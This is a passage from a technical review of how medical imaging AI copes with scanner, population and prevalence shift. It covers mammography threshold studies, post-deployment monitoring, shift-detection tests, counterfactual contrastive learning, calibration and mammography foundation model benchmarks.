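Thresholds set in advance gave more consistent results in a study that Glocker co-authored. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (Sharma, Ng and colleagues, 2023) tested Mia on 275,900 cases from the same four makers as in the UPA study. On the three makes used in Britain, sensitivity ranged only from 76.9% to 79.9% and specificity from 89.2% to 89.9%. Kheiron had developed Mia on images from all four makers, which may explain why its results varied less than those of Roschewitz and colleagues' model.

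Both figures were higher on the Hungarian Giotto scanners, at 85.7% and 96.1%. A shift in the threshold cannot explain this, since it would raise one figure and lower the other. The women screened in the two countries may have differed, and the study counted cancers that appeared within two years of screening in Hungary but within three in Britain.

In double reading, two people read each mammogram and a further reading settles disagreements. For their main result, Sharma and colleagues simulated replacing the second reader with Mia. For every scanner maker, cancer detection, recalls and the other main measures were at least "non-inferior", meaning no more than 10% worse in relative terms. They estimate that using Mia this way would save 30% to 45% of the readers' work.

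The simulation, however, is a weak test of the threshold. Whenever Mia disagreed with the first reader, the team used the historical arbitration or, if there was none, the historical second reader's opinion. Mia could therefore change the outcome only by agreeing with a first reader whom colleagues had overruled. A system that always disagreed with the first reader would have sent every case to arbitration and still reproduced the historical decisions. A bad threshold would show up mainly as extra arbitration, which did rise from 3.3% to 12.3% of cases. Reviewers of an early version of the study for the UK National Screening Committee were also concerned that assumptions in a simulation were inappropriate.

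Oberije, Currie and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results*, asked whether a later version of such a system works equally well for different women. Their study, ARIES, covered 306,839 cases from north London, Devon and Gateshead. None of the development data came from these centres, so ARIES meets the standard of testing on left-out sites. Sharma and colleagues state only that none of the participants' data had been used in development.

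In ARIES, the simulated detection rate was 8.0 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 8.1 without it. The rate fell slightly in every subgroup by centre, age, breast density and ethnicity, but always within the study's 5% margin. The largest fall was among White women, from 9.9 to 9.6 per 1,000. Among women of other ethnicities, it fell from 8.0 to 7.9. Only the London centre supplied data on ethnicity, and the data were missing for 17% of its cases.

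ARIES is more relevant to population shift than to scanner changes, because it doesn't break down its main results by scanner maker. Its simulations also returned disagreements to the usual human process, so they have the same weakness as the earlier simulation. A more direct measure is how often the AI alone flagged the earlier mammograms of women whose cancers emerged between screenings. It flagged 41.2% of these mammograms overall and between 33.3% and 46.8% across groups, with the highest share among women with dense breasts.

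Kheiron had a stake in both studies. The 2023 evaluation had 15 authors, of whom 11, including Glocker, were current or former Kheiron employees and two more were paid consultants, although an outside research firm carried out the main statistical analysis. The ARIES authors include Kheiron and DeepHealth staff. The clearest failures of preset thresholds in commercial systems come from studies led by people outside the companies, though the companies' involvement does not prove bias.

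### Local validation and monitoring

Roschewitz and colleagues argue that, even with UPA, hospitals still need to validate a model on representative local data, audit it regularly and examine cases where it disagrees with human readers. They reason that a scanner or its software can change at any time, often outside the AI developer's control, so a good result before deployment may no longer hold. UPA could correct the scores between audits, but regulators would have to agree to this in advance because it automatically alters the output of an approved medical device.

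Local calibration can require more data than many centres could assemble. In Scotland, Kheiron needed 16,204 examinations with 200 confirmed cancers, and then 35 more cancers to set the threshold for the new software. Watching for a change is easier, because a clinic can count how many women the AI flags on each scanner every week without knowing who has cancer. A plot of this kind revealed the software upgrades in Scotland.

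The Royal College of Radiologists recommends that British hospitals carry out similar checks in *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026). Departments should keep an inventory of their AI software and its versions, compare its performance across scanners, and be especially careful after any update. They should also track how often the AI and the radiologists disagree. In the college's example, the disagreement rate for a chest X-ray tool rises from 3% to 8% between two audits, which leads to a review of the cases.

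The guidance uses the Scottish study as a warning but merges its two findings. It attributes the flagging of nearly half of all women to the software upgrade, but that figure came from Kheiron's original threshold and included examinations from before the upgrades. The distinction matters for monitoring because a hospital that watched only for sudden changes would have detected the effect of the upgrades but not a threshold that was wrong from the first day.

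## Tests of methods that detect shift or train models to withstand it

Counting how many women an AI flags each week can reveal a sudden change, but not whether the images look different or the disease has become more common. UPA is safe only in the first case. At the MICCAI medical imaging conference in 2025, Roschewitz and colleagues presented a method that tells these causes apart without needing any diagnoses. It sorts shifts into prevalence shift, covariate shift (their term for acquisition and population shift together) and a mixture of the two.

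### Identifying the type of shift

The method compares a batch of new images with a labelled reference set, which represents the data used to validate the model.

1. Compare the model's outputs. For each class, a statistical test measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of scores in the two sets.
2. Compare the images. A neural network called an encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, its features, and a second test checks whether the two sets of features differ. If neither test finds a difference, the procedure stops.
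3. Estimate the prevalence in the new batch from the model's outputs.
4. Resample the reference set so that it has this prevalence.
5. Compare the features again. If they no longer differ, the cause is prevalence shift alone. If they still differ, there is covariate shift.
6. In that second case, compare the outputs again. If they differed before the resampling and match after it, the shift is mixed. Otherwise it is covariate shift alone.

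The feature test calculates a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average similarity within the new set + average similarity within the reference set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

If both sets come from the same source, images are as similar across the sets as within them, and the result is close to zero. To judge whether a larger value could be due to chance, the test shuffles the images between the sets many times and recalculates the value each time.

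Step 3 depends on the density ratio, which is the new prevalence of each class divided by its reference prevalence:

w = P_test(Y) / P_ref(Y)

For each class, w is the new prevalence divided by the reference prevalence. If pneumonia rises from 4% to 20% of images, w is 5 for pneumonia and 80/96, or 0.83, for its absence. The paper prints the inverse of this ratio, but its later formula multiplies the reference prevalence by w to get the new one, which works only with the ratio as given here. The new prevalence is unknown, so the method searches for the w that best reconciles the model's predictions on the new images with the reference prevalence.

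The resampling makes sense only if P(X∣Y) is fixed, meaning that diseased and healthy images each look as they did before. The preprint mistakenly gave the condition as a fixed P(Y∣X). Roschewitz and colleagues called this a typo after a reviewer questioned it, and the conference version corrects it.

### How often it finds the shift

The team tested the method on chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina. On PadChest, a Spanish chest X-ray collection from two makes of machine, the two kinds of test had almost opposite strengths. These are the shares of shifts that each detected with 1,000 new images, according to the team's reply to the reviewers:

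| Shift | Output test | Feature test |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 100% | 65% |
| Share of women | 5% | 100% |
| Scanner | 75% | 100% |

The output test and the feature test each raise a false alarm about 5% of the time when nothing has changed. Across the chest X-ray datasets, the output test detected under 5% of changes in the sex ratio, which is no better than its false alarm rate. On EMBED, an American mammography dataset, it detected about 25% of scanner shifts when given 250 exams. Feature tests detected at least 80% of these, except when the encoder had random weights. Using both tests together gave the best average result.

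The choice of encoder mattered most when shifts were subtle. A network can learn to recognise pneumonia without keeping much information about sex or the scanner. Self-supervised encoders, which learn from images without labels, keep more of this information, and with 250 images they detected 85% of sex-ratio shifts on average. A self-supervised encoder trained only on everyday photographs did as well as, and sometimes better than, those trained on medical images, so a hospital could use the method without training a new encoder.

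Roschewitz and colleagues acknowledge that Koch, Baumgartner and Berens had earlier found tests on features less accurate than tests on outputs for retinal images. Differences in the encoders or the shifts tested might explain the disagreement, but nobody has settled it.

Identifying the type of shift is harder than detecting that a shift has occurred. In the conference version, average accuracy with 500 images (or 250 mammography exams) was 91% for prevalence shift, 87% for covariate shift and 75% for mixed shifts. In the longer preprint, accuracy on mixed shifts reached 85% with 1,000 images, ranging from 75% for combined shifts in sex and prevalence on PadChest to 100% on the retinal images.

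### What the method can miss

The team made all these shifts by resampling. For example, they simulated a new mix of scanners by drawing more PadChest images from one machine and fewer from the other. The true shift is therefore known and can be used to check a method's output, but real hospitals change in less orderly ways. *Managing Data Shifts in Clinical AI* describes a test of similar label-free methods on ten years of data from more than 143,000 patients in seven hospitals, but the data were health records, not images.

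The method could also fail if a new scanner raises every score. Step 3 can register the change as a rise in disease, and the resampling may then make the reference outputs match the new ones, so step 6 would wrongly classify the shift as mixed. The PadChest results are somewhat reassuring, because scanner changes altered the outputs on that dataset and the method still correctly identified more than 80% of those scanner changes with 500 images. On EMBED, the outputs changed too little to test the problem properly.

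One of the conference's reviewers similarly worried that a change in outputs might reflect a model's poor performance on new data and not a change in disease. The reviewer also asked why hospitals shouldn't just monitor labels and patient records. Roschewitz and colleagues replied that labels such as biopsy results can take weeks, and that records show only changes in what someone wrote down. That is a good answer, and the reviewer, who had first recommended rejection, accepted the paper. But the reviewer also asked whether an encoder might fail to represent some kinds of change, and that question remains open. The team could only show that self-supervised encoders did better than the others on the shifts they tested.

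Another reviewer objected that the team had not tested any corrections, so the value of knowing the type of shift was unproven. The paper has no experiment in which a hospital identifies a shift, applies the matching remedy and gets better results than it would have otherwise. The method also cannot separate population shift from acquisition shift, which a hospital would need to do before using UPA. The team suggests adding patient and scanner records to help tell them apart.

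Neither test can detect annotation shift, because the images and the model's outputs stay the same while the correct answers change. More generally, *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) notes that tests for covariate shift assume a fixed relation between inputs and outcomes, an assumption that hospitals usually cannot verify.

Even a correct alarm doesn't mean that the model has got worse. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, a paper from Glocker's group, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) trained pneumonia classifiers on PadChest images from one make of machine and tested them on images from the other. Performance fell substantially in one direction but rose in the other, although the team had matched the images for age and pneumonia. In *TriALS* (2026), a comparison of methods for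 outlining liver tumours on CT scans, scanner noise and resolution differed significantly between hospitals but accuracy did not. However, that study compared only six or seven teams' methods, so it could easily have missed a real difference. A monitoring system that treats every shift as a failure will therefore waste some of its users' time. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a weekly test would also raise two or three alarms a year when nothing had changed.

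### Training on the same image from another scanner

The alternative to detecting scanner changes is to train a model that is less sensitive to them. In *Counterfactual contrastive learning*, Roschewitz, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) generate an image of how an X-ray would have looked on a different machine, then train an encoder to represent both versions similarly.

Contrastive learning normally makes two altered copies of each image, for instance by cropping it and changing the contrast. The encoder turns every copy into a list of numbers, and training minimises this loss:

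loss = −log [ exp(s(a, b)/τ) / Σ exp(s(a, k)/τ) ]

Here a and b are copies of one image, s measures how similar two copies' features are, and τ is a constant. The sum runs over every copy in the batch except a itself. The loss is small when a is much closer to b than to copies of other images, so the encoder learns to ignore whatever differs between a and b. But changing the contrast imitates a change of scanner poorly, so the new method makes b from the generated image.

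The generator first infers a hidden description z of the image, which should capture the anatomy. It then predicts each pixel from z and the name of the scanner, and carries over whatever the prediction missed in the real image:

new pixel = prediction for scanner B + (real pixel − prediction for scanner A)

If a pixel is 0.52 in the real image and the predictions are 0.50 for scanner A and 0.60 for scanner B, the new pixel is 0.62. The generator also learned less obvious characteristics of each machine's images. For example, some PadChest images from one maker have text printed on them, and the generator removes it when converting them to the other maker's style.

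Roschewitz, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) give the fullest results in *Robust image representations with counterfactual contrastive learning*. They froze each encoder and trained a simple classifier on its features to detect pneumonia or grade breast density. The table compares ordinary and counterfactual contrastive learning when labels were scarce.

| Test images | Labelled images for training | Gain in ROC-AUC, percentage points |
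|---|---|---|
| EMBED, Clearview CSm scanner | 2,230 | 3 |
| EMBED, Senographe Pristina scanner | 2,230 | 1.3 |
| EMBED, Lorad Selenia scanner | 2,230 | 0.7 |
| VinDr-Mammo (outside data) | 560 to 1,121 | 4 to 6 |
| PadChest, Imaging scanner | 3,249 | 2.5 |
| PadChest, Philips scanner | 3,249 | 0.6 |

About 90% of EMBED comes from a single type of scanner, and the three in the table are among the rare ones. Gains were largest on these scanners and on the outside data, VinDr-Mammo. With many labels the differences mostly disappeared, since a classifier can then learn to read each scanner's images separately. The encoder was not trained on VinDr-Mammo, but the classifier on top of it was trained on VinDr-Mammo labels, so this was an easier test than moving a finished model to a new hospital.

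The gains were smaller and less consistent when the team added the same generated images to the training set as separate examples rather than pairing them. Pairing also made the scanner harder to recognise from the features, with accuracy falling from 85% to 68%. The scanner was still easy to identify, but the classifiers improved. Rahbar had a worse outcome when deleting site information from finished brain models, which ruined their outlines of the brain.

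### How good the synthetic images must be

Roschewitz and colleagues measured realism by how often a generated mammogram fooled a classifier trained to recognise scanners. Their main generator succeeded 77% of the time, a barely trained version 49%, and an improved one 96%. Training with even the weakest generator did no worse than ordinary contrastive learning. The best one added up to 4 points on the Pristina, the rarest scanner, but made little difference on some others. The researchers conclude that a success rate above 80% is good enough.

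Fooling a scanner classifier doesn't prove that the patient's anatomy is intact. The team assumes that the scanner is unrelated to the other causes of an image's appearance, such as disease. But in the PadChest test images that Stammel and colleagues used, pneumonia appeared in 437 of 7,156 images from one make of machine (6.1%) and 216 of 10,837 from the other (2.0%). A generator trained on such data could learn to add or remove signs of pneumonia when it changes the scanner, and the encoder would then learn to ignore those signs. Since pneumonia detection improved, this can't have been a severe problem here, but it could be in a dataset with a stronger link between scanner and disease.

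The same approach can address population shift. When the team generated images of the opposite sex, pneumonia detection in women improved by 2 points on PadChest and 5 points on CheXpert with few labels. On a third dataset, the gap between the sexes narrowed partly because results for men got slightly worse.

*Pixel-level Counterfactual Contrastive Learning for Medical Image Segmentation* (Lafargue-Hauret, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to outlining lungs partly hidden by fluid. The best version without labels achieved a Dice overlap score of 92.8%, compared with 92.3% for an existing contrastive method and 87.1% without contrastive training. The half-point difference is small compared with the variation between test runs, which used only 70 hand-labelled images, so most of the benefit seems to come from contrastive learning in general.

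### Synthetic images as a test

The generator can also create test images. Stammel and colleagues converted images to another scanner's style, measured how much each classifier's performance changed, and compared this with the change on real images from that scanner. Common robustness tests, such as blurring images or altering their brightness, underestimated the real drop in performance.

For scanner changes in chest X-rays, the predicted and real changes in performance had a correlation of 0.93, against 0.30 for the best simple alteration. The 0.93 overstates how well the method predicts, because the 18 classifiers fell into two groups, one that improved and one that got worse, and getting both directions right is enough to produce a high correlation. A rank-based measure was lower, at 0.49, but still well above the 0.13 for the simple alteration.

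In mammography, the synthetic test correctly predicted the direction of the change in performance in 96% of cases but underestimated some losses. Its average error in ROC-AUC for the Senograph 2000D scanner was 0.031, hardly better than the 0.033 from a simple change in brightness curve. For the Clearview, the synthetic test's average error was 0.003, compared with 0.013 for the brightness change.

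Training the generator requires images from the new scanner, though not diagnoses, so the test can't predict how a model will behave on a machine that nobody has collected images from. Stammel and colleagues leave it to future work to ask radiologists whether the generated images look right. In *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (2026), an experienced radiologist rated synthetic mammograms slightly less realistic than real ones, but that generator removed lesions and did not imitate a different scanner.

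### Calibration under shift

A model that ranks patients well on a new scanner may still give misleading probabilities. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, compared ways of correcting this, using 420 models trained on eight tasks, four of them medical. The simplest is temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant T before converting them to probabilities. If the raw scores for two classes differ by 3, the model gives the higher-scoring class a probability of 95%. Setting T to 2 lowers that probability to 82%.

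Developers usually choose T on images like those in the training set, which leaves models overconfident on other images. The team found that adding unrelated photographs of textures such as fabric improved calibration on shifted data. They recommend about one of these for every ten ordinary images. With this addition, temperature scaling worked at least as well as a more elaborate method designed for shifted data.

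However, methods that improved calibration on shifted data often worsened it on the original data, so a hospital whose scanner never changes could be worse off. Temperature scaling with T above 1 moves every probability towards an even split between the classes, so it can't undo a scanner effect that pushes all scores upwards.

Averaging several models helped in every setting, but the advice for this approach is different. It worked best to calibrate each model before averaging and to leave out the texture photographs. Fine-tuning foundation models, which are already trained on very large image collections, also gave better calibration than training from scratch. Combining averaging with fine-tuned foundation models gave the best results.

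### Foundation models for mammography

In a July 2026 benchmark, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether such pretraining also protects a model's ranking performance. They used 15 foundation models pretrained on everyday photographs, general medical images or mammograms, some with accompanying text. They trained the classifiers on top of these models on one dataset per task: VinDr-Mammo from Vietnam for BI-RADS, EMBED for density and an Australian dataset for cancer. Unlike the VinDr-Mammo test of contrastive learning, this benchmark used no labels from the outside datasets for training.

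The loss for BI-RADS and density averaged 9.2 points but differed widely between models. The table gives five models' mean ROC-AUC on outside data.

| Model | Pretraining | BI-RADS | Density | Cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammo-FM | Mammograms with clinical reports | 0.688 | 0.846 | 0.714 |
| MaMA | Mammograms with text made from their records | 0.646 | 0.865 | 0.718 |
| DINOv3 | Everyday photographs | 0.635 | 0.848 | 0.677 |
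| DINOv3-EMBED | The same, then EMBED mammograms | 0.601 | 0.853 | 0.626 |
| RAD-DINO | General radiology images | 0.588 | 0.845 | 0.565 |

Training on more mammograms did not reliably help. Further training on EMBED improved DINOv3 slightly on density but made it worse on the other two tasks. The best models were also trained on text, although DINOv3, which was trained without medical text, beat several models built for mammography. Mammo-FM had the highest BI-RADS score, but it would correctly rank a random pair of exams from different categories only about 69% of the time.

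Model rankings on the home data predicted rankings on other datasets fairly well for BI-RADS (rank correlation 0.89), but less well for cancer (0.61). Mammo-FM's higher average than MaMA on BI-RADS came from two unusual datasets, one of scanned film and one of mammograms taken with a contrast agent. The two models performed about the same on the other three.

When the team plotted the models' features, images from different datasets remained visibly separate, even for the two strongest models. A model can evidently perform well on data from elsewhere while its features still partly reflect where an image came from, which fits the modest drop in scanner recognition under contrastive learning.

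The benchmark probably understates what these models could achieve, because full fine-tuning might give better results than a simple classifier. But some models were pretrained on images from the "outside" datasets, which may have helped them a little. The losses can't be attributed to scanners alone, because prevalence and labelling also differ between the datasets.
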